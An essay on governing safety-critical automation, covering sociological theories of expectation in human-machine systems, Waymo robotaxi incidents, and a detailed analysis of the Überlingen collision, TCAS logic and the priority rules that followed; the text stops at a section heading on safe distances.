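# Governing safety-critical automation: rules, institutions and trust where people and machines act together

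## What it means to have stable expectations of machines

Safety-critical automation is the use of machines to make decisions where a wrong decision can injure or kill people. Examples include autopilots, collision-warning devices in aircraft and driverless taxis. These machines usually act alongside people, such as pilots, air traffic controllers, drivers and pedestrians. Sociologists of technology call this a hybrid system, meaning one in which human and machine decision-makers affect each other's results. It works safely only if everyone in it can predict well enough what the others will do, and much law, engineering and everyday custom exists to make those predictions reliable.

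In *Creating Order in Hybrid Systems*, Weyer and Reineke (2005) ask how social order emerges when some of the decision-makers are not human. Johannes Weyer, a sociologist of technology at Dortmund, wrote the main argument, and Simone Reineke added an appendix on the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen. Weyer regarded the release of decision-making machines into daily life as an experiment on society that would require at least 15 years of learning and might well lead to accidents. Those 15 years have passed, and Waymo's driverless taxis now run in 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). They keep encountering situations they are not prepared to handle.

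### An encounter at a crossing

On a Friday morning in late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell in a crosswalk while crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with her father. A Waymo taxi stopped within 13 feet (about four metres) of her. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports that the father believes the car nearly ran over his daughter, while Waymo maintains that it would not have hit her.

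A car may be on course to stop in time while the pedestrian in front of it has no way of knowing that. When a human is driving, pedestrians in ambiguous situations look for eye contact or a wave of the hand to confirm what the driver intends. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) points out that a fully automated car has no driver to give these signals, so the pedestrian loses that direct confirmation.

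The car's software, in turn, has to predict whether the person at the kerb will step out, and people are not consistent about this. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a simulated pedestrian, built for testing automated driving, that reproduces ten crossing behaviours documented in real people. When it steps out depends on how long it has waited, the car's speed and time to arrival, and whether the car shows signs of yielding. Once on the road, it may run, turn back or abandon the crossing. To test for impatience, the researchers put the simulated pedestrian at the kerb and sent car after car towards it with the same time to arrival, which the model at first rejected as too short. A person may accept a gap they rejected a minute earlier, and the car's software has to allow for that.

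The two predictions also depend on each other. A pedestrian steps out if she thinks the car will brake, and the car brakes if its software predicts that she will step out. Game theorists model this as the game of chicken, in which two parties head for the same spot. Each would rather the other gave way, but both would rather give way than collide. In a sequential version, they choose repeatedly as they get closer. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) tested the sequential model with a physical vehicle in a controlled experiment and found that people's yielding followed the S-shaped curve the model predicts. This is decent evidence that people treat the machine as another player whose moves respond to theirs, though participants in an experiment have more reason than people on Sanchez Street to think that nobody will let the car hit them.

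When a mistake can kill, people need to be nearly certain of what others will do before they act on it. Suppose the pedestrian loses D by waiting and C in a collision, and thinks the car will give way with probability p. Her average loss from stepping out is (1 − p)C, so stepping out is better than waiting only if p is greater than 1 − D/C. If a collision is a million times worse than a short wait, p has to exceed 0.999999. The threshold is lower at real crossings, because both sides can still stop after the first step, but a fair guess is still not enough.

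### Double contingency

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons named this mutual dependence "double contingency" in 1951. Vanderstraeten (2002), in *Parsons, Luhmann and the Theorem of Double Contingency*, traces the idea back to a distinction between objects that respond to our expectations and have expectations of us, such as a mother or a friend, and objects that do neither, such as food. Anyone dealing with another person therefore has to form a view of what that person expects, because those expectations will shape the person's reaction. The other person has to do the same. If each waits for the other to commit, neither can act, as when a driver and a pedestrian each wait for the other to go first.

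Parsons's solution was a shared culture. People grow up with the same norms, so each can assume that the other knows what is proper. Vanderstraeten objects that this assumes shared norms without explaining where they come from. Parsons mostly used "contingent" to mean "dependent on", but the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann redefined it as "could also be otherwise". In his account, double contingency arises whenever two parties who each choose among several options meet. Norms do not remove the problem, which returns with every new encounter, although in practice people never start from complete uncertainty.

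Luhmann's version suits machines better. Parsons's solution cannot apply in its original form, because a driverless car has had no upbringing. The car does choose among options, though, and its choice depends on what the pedestrian does. People may dispute whether anything inside the car deserves to be called an "expectation", but the pedestrian already has the practical difficulty of anticipating a car that is responding to them.

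The sociologist Elena Esposito has taken Luhmann's theory furthest in this direction. In *Artificial Communication?*, Esposito (2017) argues that algorithms became more efficient once their makers tried to reproduce the ability to communicate instead of human thought. In *Opacity and Complexity of Learning Black Boxes*, Esposito (2021) adds that people do not have to understand opaque learning algorithms, but have to control them as communication partners. If that is correct, people can form workable expectations of a machine without knowing its inner workings, just as they can of a neighbour without knowing how the neighbour's brain works. However, the argument is theoretical, and misreading an automated car does more damage than misreading an algorithm in an office.

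### Certainty of expectation

The father on Sanchez Street lacked certainty of expectation, which means being able to count on others, human or machine, to behave predictably. Weyer took the term from the sociologist Uwe Schimank, who argued in 1992 that people need at least some of it to pursue goals, and that it develops from their earlier dealings with one another.

Stable expectations also make learning possible. A person acts on what she knows, finds that the plan fails, corrects her knowledge and tries again. This works only if the world stays the same long enough for the correction to be useful. Weyer gives the example of a driver who passes a kindergarten at an electronic speed limit of 40 km/h and, a little further on, sees an advertisement for pizza. The next day the car slows itself to 30 km/h, for reasons the driver never learns, and the advertisement is gone. A real case had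 already occurred in December 2002, when Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, introduced prices that, as Weyer and Reineke describe them, changed every few hours. Passengers were used to reliable information, and the confusion alone led many to stop taking the train, though no one was in danger. The company withdrew the scheme in July 2003.

This difficulty is greater with driverless cars, because an update can change how a whole fleet behaves. The new version may well be safer, but what pedestrians, cyclists and police officers had learned about the old one may no longer apply, and they cannot tell from the outside of the car that its software has changed.

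A machine can have a good safety record and still be unpredictable. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation into the company's taxis. According to Waymo's own data, they are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. The investigation also found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, and disruption to emergency services. A car that always stopped in time, but at moments nobody could foresee, would have a low injury rate and still leave people unable to decide when to cross.

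### When the expectation fails

Luhmann sorted expectations by how people respond when those expectations are not met. He set out the distinction in *A Sociological Theory of Law* (2014; German original 1972), and the glossary *Unlocking Luhmann*, by Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, explains it briefly. People revise a cognitive expectation when it is disappointed. Drivers expect asphalt not to sink, for example, and if a stretch sinks, they change their view of that road. People uphold a normative expectation despite the disappointment. When a driver runs a red light, nobody concludes that red now means go. The two attitudes blend in ordinary life, but science is the organised form of the cognitive one, since new findings change the theory, and law is the organised form of the normative one, since breaking a law does not change it.

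People's expectations of simple tools are almost entirely cognitive. If a drill jams, its owner learns not to rely on it and perhaps buys another. People have both cognitive and normative expectations of driverless cars. A pedestrian who notices that these cars brake late, and waits longer next time, has revised a cognitive expectation. The father's account of what happened to his daughter sounds more like a reproach: a car ought not to come that close to a child, whatever its stopping distance. Reproaching the car itself makes little sense, so people direct the normative expectation at the company that runs it.

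The company's engineers can then rewrite the machine's behaviour to meet the existing expectation. This kind of correction is rarely possible with human offenders. Courts can punish a careless driver but can't ensure that the driver improves.

Two things can go wrong when people combine expectations about what a machine ought to do with expectations about what it will do. A pedestrian may confuse "the car ought to stop" with "the car will stop" and step out because they are in the right. Or people may accept every failing of the machine and work around it, which leaves pedestrians to do the adapting. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, retells an example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour that shows how easily this happens. When the mechanical door closer replaced the porter, everyone who used the door had to learn to wait for the right moment and get through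 in time, though nobody minds this much with a door. Users have expectations of a device, and its design also requires them to adapt.

### Rules, norms, institutions and trust

Rules, norms and institutions can turn a guess about what others will do into an expectation that people can act on. A rule explicitly states what someone must, may or must not do in a given situation, for example that drivers must give way at a crosswalk. A norm is a shared expectation, written or not, of how people ought to behave, and others disapprove when someone breaks it. An institution is a lasting arrangement of rules, roles and sanctions that people can rely on without knowing each other. Examples include air traffic control and traffic law, with its licences, police and courts.

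Alston (2024), in *Norms, institutions, and digital veils of uncertainty*, argues that institutions can handle only situations somebody has foreseen, because they have to specify conduct and penalties in advance. Norms are less precise, but people apply them to unforeseen situations as readily as to familiar ones. Alston writes about digital networks, whose fixed protocols cover a great deal but leave gaps that users' norms have to fill. Software that follows explicit instructions on the street has the same limit as Alston's institutions. It does well until it meets a situation its makers did not anticipate, which is where the trouble that The Star describes begins.

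Trust is the willingness to depend on a person, a machine or an organisation without being able to check it fully. It is better kept separate from certainty of expectation, which concerns how predictable the other party is, although Weyer treats the two as nearly the same. Trust concerns what someone is prepared to do about the uncertainty that remains. A person can have either without the other. For example, a passenger may doze in a car whose behaviour nobody can predict, and a pilot may refuse to rely on a device that has always behaved as expected.

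### Control and coordination

Governance is the wider term for how people bring order to such a system. Scholars use it in many senses, and some reserve it for cooperation between the state and private bodies. *Governance of complex systems* (Weyer, Adelt and Hoffmann, 2015) proposes a neutral definition of governance as a particular combination of two basic mechanisms, control and coordination.

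Control is one actor deliberately steering the behaviour of others, with influence running in one direction. It can be soft, using prices, incentives or information that leave the choice to those being steered, or strong, using orders and bans. Road traffic relies heavily on soft control, such as traffic recommendations and road charges, to influence drivers' choice of route, whereas participants in civil aviation receive strict orders. People can disobey even an order, so on this definition an attempt at control still counts as control when it fails.

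In coordination, actors adjust to each other without any of them being in charge. In Max Weber's standard example, two cyclists riding towards each other adjust on the spot so that they can pass, each thinking only of their own journey. Coordination can also be slow and deliberate, as when companies and public bodies negotiate a solution that all of them can accept. Weyer and colleagues expect to find few pure cases of either mechanism, and a crosswalk fits that expectation. The law sets who has priority, and the driver and pedestrian settle who actually moves with a glance. Without a driver, either the law or some new signal has to replace the glance.

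### Machines as decision-makers

Weber's cyclists are both human, whereas treating a driverless car as a party to coordination seems to imply that a machine can act. Philosophers have long argued about whether it can. In 2002, the German sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer avoided this argument by treating agency, the capacity to act, as a matter of degree.

At the lowest level, acting means causing a change, as door closers and cash machines do. Schrape remarks that bank customers often cannot tell whether a person or a program handled a transaction, and have no reason to care as long as it works. At the middle level, acting means being able to do otherwise. A navigation system, for example, compares possible routes and selects one. This level ranges from picking an item off a fixed list to generating new options. The highest level is intention, which means guiding one's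 behaviour by reasons and explaining it in terms of them.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer propose studying when people attribute intentions to each other and to machines, without claiming that machines have intentions in the way people believe they themselves do. They note that human intentions are less individual than we like to think, since much everyday behaviour follows patterns people pick up from each other. How action is divided between people and devices in a given case then becomes a question for observation. Weyer gives the example of a car that brakes for a child. An onlooker often cannot tell whether the driver or the brake assistant acted, and can say only that the two made a decision together.

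The middle level is enough to analyse the encounter at the crossing. The taxi could brake, slow down or continue, and its choice depended on the people in front of it. Double contingency in Luhmann's sense requires only this. One can study the taxi as a decision-maker and ask what makes its decisions predictable without settling whether it is conscious.

Schrape adds a warning that two agents on the same level of the scale may have very different resources to draw on. People bring a lifetime of unrelated experience to a problem and sometimes solve it with knowledge from another field. John Boyd Dunlop, for example, had worked with rubber as a veterinarian before he developed the air-filled bicycle tyre. The warning is fair, but inventions that took years are weak evidence of whether people or machines cope better when they have half a second to react in traffic.

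Weyer's own, more fundamental objection is that the graded concept accepts every possible division of labour between people and machines but offers no standard for telling a desirable one from a dangerous one. It gives neither party a privileged position and does not model what happens when they interact, so it overlooks the risks. Weyer contrasts it with the work of Gene Rochlin, whose *Trapped in the Net* (1998) drew on cases from computer trading, the military and other fields. Rochlin expected networked machines to make society more vulnerable and to use up the slack that lets people react to the unexpected. Weyer also feared that roles would reverse, and that as machines come to behave like strategists, people may be reduced to adapting.

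The objection is right that the scale lacks a standard for judging who should do what, but this does not show that the scale is wrong, since it can describe who does what without judging it. In safety-critical settings, the missing standard is not hard to supply, because it matters whether people get hurt and whether they had a fair chance of seeing the danger coming. Weyer's *Modes of Governance of Hybrid Systems* moves in this direction. It examines how order emerges when people and machines act together, whereas most of the earlier literature was about whether machines have agency.

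### What a participant needs to know

A pedestrian, pilot or police officer in a hybrid system of people and machines needs to know how the machine will act, whose decision prevails if they and the machine disagree, and who answers for any harm. Knowing one of these does not tell them the other two.

A car that obeyed every sign and lane marking would be highly predictable, but it would still be in the wrong if it ignored an officer in the junction waving it the other way. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that roughly this problem arose in November 2026. Waymo recalled its fleet through a software update because the cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections under manual control. California regulators had already banned the cars from the state's freeways that month after a string of incidents, including one in which a taxi tried to drive past a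 rolling police roadblock. Such situations call for a priority rule, which fixes whose decision prevails when a person and a machine disagree. The lack of a consistent priority rule helped cause the collision at Überlingen.

Responsibility for harm can be simple to assign. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) describes a crash in which, by Waymo's account, a human driver hit its car from behind while it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely. This old rule fitted the case because it doesn't require drivers to predict what the car in front will do. If they keep enough distance, it makes no difference why that car brakes or who, if anyone, is driving it. Had the Waymo hit a car ahead of it, there would have been no driver to cite, and police would have needed a rule specifying who is responsible in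 the driver's place.

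## Who decides when a person and a machine disagree

Airline pilots can receive opposite instructions from a person and a machine within seconds. Air traffic controllers tell them to climb or descend, and so does the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a cockpit device that warns of nearby aircraft and issues an instruction when a collision is close. Pilots therefore need a rule for which one to follow, but in 2002 the international rules did not make this clear. On 1 July of that year, two jets collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board, after one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

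### How TCAS arrives at an instruction

TCAS works without ground radar by sending radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders (radios that reply automatically) send back the aircraft's altitude. It calculates the distance from the time a reply takes to arrive, and the closing speed from how the distance changes between replies, which come about once a second when the other aircraft is close. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

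The computer then estimates how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest. This estimate is called tau, and Weyer and Reineke trace it to a formula that the American physicist John S. Morell devised in 1956:

tau = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft that are 12,000 metres apart and closing at 400 metres per second have a tau of 30 seconds. A time limit works better than a distance limit because pilots need roughly the same time to react at any speed. TCAS makes a similar calculation for height. It issues an alert only if the aircraft are close, or soon will be, both horizontally and vertically.

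The plain formula fails when aircraft close slowly. Suppose two jets fly almost parallel and drift together at 10 metres per second. With a limit of 35 seconds, there would be no alert until they were 350 metres apart, and a slight turn by either could cause a collision with almost no warning. TCAS therefore uses a modified tau:

modified tau = (r² − D²) ÷ (r × v)

Here r is the distance, v is the closing speed and D is a fixed safety distance. For the more urgent kind of alert at normal cruising heights, D is 1.1 nautical miles, or about 2,040 metres. As r shrinks towards D, the modified tau falls to zero however slowly the aircraft are closing. The two drifting jets would now set off the alert at about 2,220 metres. The correction hardly matters in fast encounters. In the first example, it lowers tau from 30 seconds to about 29.

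Alerts come in two stages. A traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare, but pilots must not manoeuvre in response to it alone. A resolution advisory instructs them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives the time limit as 20 to 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 15 to 35 seconds for a resolution advisory, depending on altitude. The limits are shorter at low altitude. Longer ones would give more protection there but also more needless alarms, since aircraft near airports routinely fly close together.

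The computer chooses the direction by projecting what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), the German investigation of the Überlingen collision, says the projection assumes that the pilot starts within five seconds and gently reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers exchange their choices by radio, so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". If both computers pick the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address switches. This rule is arbitrary, but it works because every unit applies it.

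The pilot then switches off the autopilot, flies the manoeuvre by hand, tells the controller and returns to the assigned altitude once TCAS announces "clear of conflict". The computer chooses the manoeuvre and the pilot carries it out.

### The last minute at Überlingen

A Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet (about 11,000 metres), and their paths crossed almost at right angles.

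A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. The other controller on duty had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had left the radar system without its visual conflict warning. The controller was also moving between two workstations to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

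The BFU reconstructed what happened next from flight recorders, voice recordings, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Boeing | Tupolev | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 21:34:49 | | Instructor orders a descent before the controller has finished speaking | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
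| 21:34:56 | Advisory to descend; captain switches off the autopilot two seconds later | Advisory to climb, just as the pilot pushes the nose down | Finishes the instruction |
| 21:34:59 | | Copilot points out the advisory to climb; instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 21:35:03 | | Instructor acknowledges the repeated instruction | Repeats the instruction, then gives the wrong direction for the other aircraft |
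| 21:35:10 | Advisory to descend faster | Descent continues | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | | Does not notice the report |
| 21:35:24 | | Advisory to climb faster; copilot points it out again | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The stored data can be used to check the formula. When the traffic advisories came, the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart and closing at about 718 knots, giving a tau of 50 seconds. At the resolution advisories they were 7.11 nautical miles apart, giving a tau of 36 seconds. The modified tau values are about 49 and 35 seconds, against limits of 48 and 35, and the recorded times may be off by a second. The aircraft collided 50 seconds after the first alert and 36 seconds after the second. TCAS had estimated the remaining time correctly, and both crews received their advisories in the same second.

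The recordings show that the controller began speaking seven seconds before the TCAS advisory to climb, but some later accounts give a different order. In Weyer and Reineke, Weyer writes in the main text that both TCAS units had already issued their instructions when the controller first spoke, while Reineke writes in the appendix that the controller's first instruction coincided with the advisory to climb. The order matters for judging the Tupolev's crew, because they had accepted a legitimate instruction and begun to descend by the time TCAS contradicted it.

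Weyer also writes that the pilot at the controls insisted on following TCAS. According to the BFU, the objections came from the copilot, who was sitting behind the commander and had no official duties on that flight. The pilot at the controls did pull back on the column six seconds after the advisory. The investigators thought this might have been a late response to TCAS, but that the pilot was more likely just adjusting the rate of descent.

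### Two rules that could not be mixed

The operator's manual clearly required the Boeing's crew to start the manoeuvre immediately and never to fly in the opposite direction. They began in time, and the BFU judged their response correct.

The Tupolev's manual was ambiguous. It described obeying controllers and keeping a visual lookout as the most important protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The table of responses to TCAS advisories was headed "Recommendation to the crew". But elsewhere the manual prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. The instructor's decision was therefore defensible, even though it broke that rule. Russia's national rules of the air may have made a descent seem even more natural. They required a pilot who saw another aircraft on the left at the same height to descend, and the Boeing was on the left. Those rules did not apply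 over Germany, and the investigators thought that right-of-way rules had played no practical part.

International rules did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots free to use their best judgement in resolving a conflict. It also warned them against flying opposite to an advisory, but put the warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow TCAS advisories without delay. European guidance advised pilots to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicted with it, but had no legal force for either aircraft. The BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes of the accident.

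A rough calculation shows how much depended on both crews following the same rule. Suppose that a crew obeying TCAS waits five seconds and then reaches 1,500 feet per minute as the designers assumed, that a crew ignoring it without a controller's instruction stays level, and that the Tupolev, if it follows the controller, descends as it actually did. The vertical distance between the aircraft as their paths cross is then:

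| | Tupolev follows TCAS | Tupolev follows the controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Boeing follows TCAS** | about 1,500 feet | collision |
| **Boeing stays level** | about 750 feet | about 1,100 feet |

The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller, who had told only the Tupolev to move. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. The Tupolev's instructor may not have known that when TCAS tells one crew to climb, it normally tells the other to descend. A crew that disobeys such an instruction loses its protection and may also fly into the path the other crew has been told to take.

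This result explains why aviation needs a single priority rule, but not why TCAS should prevail over the controller. Weyer and Reineke set out the arguments for the controller that lay behind the Russian practice: controllers have redundant equipment and a picture of the whole airspace, and can normally resolve a conflict many minutes ahead, whereas TCAS has no backup unit and cannot detect every aircraft. These are good reasons to leave the ordinary separation of aircraft to controllers.

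The reasons for following the controller carry less weight in the last 35 seconds. The Zurich controller's screen refreshed only every 12 seconds, and speaking the first instruction took almost eight. TCAS updated its estimate every second and had a direct link to the other aircraft's computer. A resolution advisory also means that ordinary separation has failed or is about to. The controller may still have information that TCAS lacks, such as the position of an aircraft without a transponder, but has little time to explain it.

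Aviation can use both air traffic control and TCAS if a priority rule sets when each applies. Pilots follow the controller until TCAS issues a resolution advisory, follow TCAS until the conflict is over, and then follow the controller again. Weyer concluded that air traffic control relies on central control and TCAS on self-organisation, and that aviation could not rely on both at once. That holds when there is no such rule, as in the Tupolev's cockpit, where nobody had established when one gave way to the other.

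### What the controller did not know

Such a handover works only if the controller knows it has happened. ICAO's procedures already prohibited controllers from redirecting an aircraft once its pilot had reported following an advisory. But the pilot had to make this report by voice, because TCAS did not automatically send its advisories to the ground.

The Boeing's crew made their report 23 seconds after the advisory. The BFU considered this delay too long in general, but said the crew could not have reported earlier on such a busy frequency. The beginning of the report was unintelligible because both pilots spoke at once, and the rest coincided with a call from the Airbus at the controller's other workstation. The radar screen did not show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision.

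A data link could not have prevented the controller's first instruction, which began before either aircraft had a resolution advisory. It might have prevented the second, which came seven seconds after the advisories, if they had reached the controller's screen quickly enough. The second instruction mattered because it cut short the crew's discussion and confirmed the instructor's decision. The investigators recommended that ICAO start work on an automatic link. Some European control centres now display resolution advisories to controllers, but many pilots still rely on a radio call to report them.

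Controllers would also need to know exactly what to do with the information from the link. A controller who sees an advisory and tries to improve on it recreates the same conflict. The controller should instead stop telling that aircraft to climb, descend or turn, and look after the other traffic.

### The priority rule since 2003

In October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories, whether a controller's contrary instruction came before, during or after the advisory. ICAO changed its operating procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory.

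The exception is narrow but necessary. TCAS tracks other aircraft, but it lacks complete information about its own aircraft's condition and what lies ahead. Its instructions may also conflict with those of another machine, the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots that they are about to hit terrain. The Tupolev's manual gave that system priority over TCAS, which makes sense because another aircraft may be able to steer away from a collision, while terrain cannot.

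Under US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that uses the exception and does not respond to a resolution advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". According to the same guidance, pilots may be reluctant to leave their assigned altitude because they fear later scrutiny by the authorities. A rule that gives the advisory priority therefore has to protect pilots who obey it. Otherwise, they may follow the controller because that seems easier to defend afterwards.

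TCAS also needed to respond better to crews who did not obey it. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its advisories during an encounter but did not, and Weyer could not determine why. The BFU explains that a reversal required, among other things, that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so they never met this condition. The designers had set strict conditions because pilots would lose confidence in a device that kept changing its instructions.

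MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which has long tested the TCAS software, reports that a change to the reversal logic was proposed in 2004 in response to European observations of weaknesses in encounters where one aircraft does not follow its advisory. Standards bodies approved the new version, 7.1, in 2008. It can detect that two aircraft are still converging in height despite the advisories, and reverse the advisories. The system therefore copes better when a crew does not follow its advisory, but pilots have more to prepare for, since a crew that has been correctly descending may suddenly have to climb.

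### Whether pilots follow the advisories

Pilots may carry out an instruction incorrectly even when a clear rule gives it priority. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes a problem that monitoring revealed after TCAS became mandatory in Europe in 2000. The advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" required pilots to climb or descend more slowly, but in many cases they increased their vertical speed instead. They misunderstood the advisory because it did not specify the direction of the change; they were not refusing to obey it. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off".

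These cases show that pilots repeatedly responded wrongly, but not what share of all responses were wrong. To calculate that share, airlines also need data on the encounters in which pilots responded correctly. These encounters are rarely investigated, but flight recorders capture them. IATA, the airline industry's association, describes a method for assessing responses from recorded data in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*. An analyst compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a chosen moment after the advisory with the speed that the standard response would have produced by then, allowing for the expected delay and acceleration.

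A compliance rate depends heavily on what counts as following an advisory. The designers assumed an aircraft would reach 1,500 feet per minute about eight seconds after the advisory. The Boeing at Überlingen took 12 to 14 seconds, yet the investigators found that its crew had reacted correctly. Its response would fail a strict test of timing but pass a test of direction. A single compliance rate would hide the difference between a slow response, which reduces the safety margin, and one in the opposite direction, which may cause a collision. Airlines should therefore report the two separately.

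Training probably explains part of the problem. The British CAA's guidance for operators, *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, notes that several operational problems during the system's introduction had been attributed to deficiencies in crew training. At Überlingen, the Boeing's pilots had practised responses in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a theoretical course and practised in a parked aircraft, but had no simulator training and, according to their operator, had never experienced a real TCAS alert. The instructor had completed the course in December 2000, so Weyer goes too far in describing him as unfamiliar with the system, but the course had given him no practice in choosing between TCAS and a controller within a few seconds.

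### Other ways to divide the decision

Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre could avoid slow and mistaken responses by pilots. Airbus has developed a function that does this. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, lists it among the additional capabilities of collision avoidance systems. If the autopilot is on when a resolution advisory comes, it carries out the instruction, and the pilots monitor it and can take over. If the autopilot is off, the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, guided by their displays.

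Weyer and Reineke were sceptical of linking TCAS directly to the autopilot. They thought more automation only moves the boundary between people and machines. Someone still has to decide which mode the system should be in, and software engineers have to foresee dangerous situations without having flown in them. This objection is weaker against the Airbus function than against an aircraft without pilots. TCAS already sets the direction, and under the current rule the pilot is supposed to follow it, so automating the manoeuvre removes little useful judgement.

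The function might not have saved the aircraft at Überlingen, though. The Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot's control of pitch in the same second that the advisory came, because they were already starting to descend. An autopilot that acts only when engaged cannot stop a crew from making the same mistake. Preventing it would require a machine that can overrule a pilot who is flying against the advisory.

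Some aircraft already have devices that intervene in this way, such as the stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward when the aircraft is about to stall. This is reasonable if the danger is well defined, the sensors are reliable and there is one correct response. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. On both flights, software responding to a false sensor reading repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Letting a machine overrule a person prevents some human errors, but the person then loses the chance to correct the machine's errors.

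Priority should go to whichever party is more likely to be right with the information and time available. When two aircraft are at risk of colliding, this is usually the collision-avoidance system (TCAS), because the danger is narrowly defined and the crew has only seconds to act. When a police officer waves a driverless taxi past a signal, it is usually the officer, who knows why the junction is under manual control. Everyone involved also has to know the rule beforehand, because even a well-chosen rule is of little use if someone expects a different one.

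### What TCAS and its successor leave unsolved

TCAS cannot help in every encounter. Its resolution advisories call only for vertical manoeuvres, and it can issue them only if the other aircraft reports its altitude. It issues none below about 1,000 feet above the ground, where there is little room to descend and aircraft often pass close to each other.

The last of these limits mattered in Washington on 29 January 2025, when a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter about 300 feet above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory followed because the jet was so low. The pilots had a warning but no instruction, and under the rules crews should not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The decision in effect stayed with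 people, and the helicopter's crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it by eye.

In its final report, the US National Transportation Safety Board named among the causes the placement of a helicopter route close to the runway's approach path and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. The two flight paths in Washington left little margin for a mistake. The crews at Überlingen had received conflicting instructions, but in Washington TCAS, whose instructions would normally take priority, gave none by design. A rule that gives TCAS priority offers no protection where TCAS gives no instructions, so other safeguards have to keep aircraft apart.

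ACAS X is the successor to TCAS. ICAO's governing council adopted the standards for it on 7 March 2022, and they became applicable that November, according to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. ACAS Xa is the version for large aircraft, and its companion, ACAS Xo, adds modes for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. EUROCONTROL lists these two and TCAS II version 7.1 as the only collision avoidance systems mandated for operations in Europe. As of April 2025, no other member of the ACAS X family was approved there.

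ACAS X chooses its advisories differently. TCAS compares tau with fixed limits and then applies a long list of hand-written rules. For ACAS X, engineers built a model of how likely aircraft are to move in various ways and assigned a cost to each undesirable outcome. A near-collision costs a great deal, an alert costs a little, and a reversal costs something in between. A computer then calculated in advance, for a very large number of situations, which advisory has the lowest expected cost:

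expected cost = cost of the advisory now + average cost of what may follow

In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the resulting table every second. The model allows for pilots who respond late or not at all, whereas the TCAS projection assumes a standard response. This should produce fewer needless alerts and better decisions when a crew does something unexpected. The drawback is that a huge table of numbers is harder to read and argue about than a written rule. Engineers can inspect the penalties used to build the table and test the results in simulations, but they may find it harder to explain to a pilot why the system issued a particular advisory.

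Little changes for the crew, however, because ACAS Xa uses much the same spoken instructions as TCAS, and pilots must still follow them over a controller's. It also suppresses resolution advisories close to the ground, so installing it on the jet in Washington would not by itself have given the pilots an instruction to climb.

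## Turning human judgement into rules a machine can follow

A priority rule settles who decides, but a machine that decides also needs to know what to do. Many rules written for people don't specify this precisely. Drivers must keep a safe distance, pilots must stay "well clear" of other aircraft, and courts ask whether a driver took reasonable care. People apply these phrases without putting a number on them, but an engineer who writes them into software has to choose one. A car can also learn to drive from examples without an explicit number, but anyone testing whether it keeps a safe distance still has to decide how many metres that is.

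### A safe distance in metres

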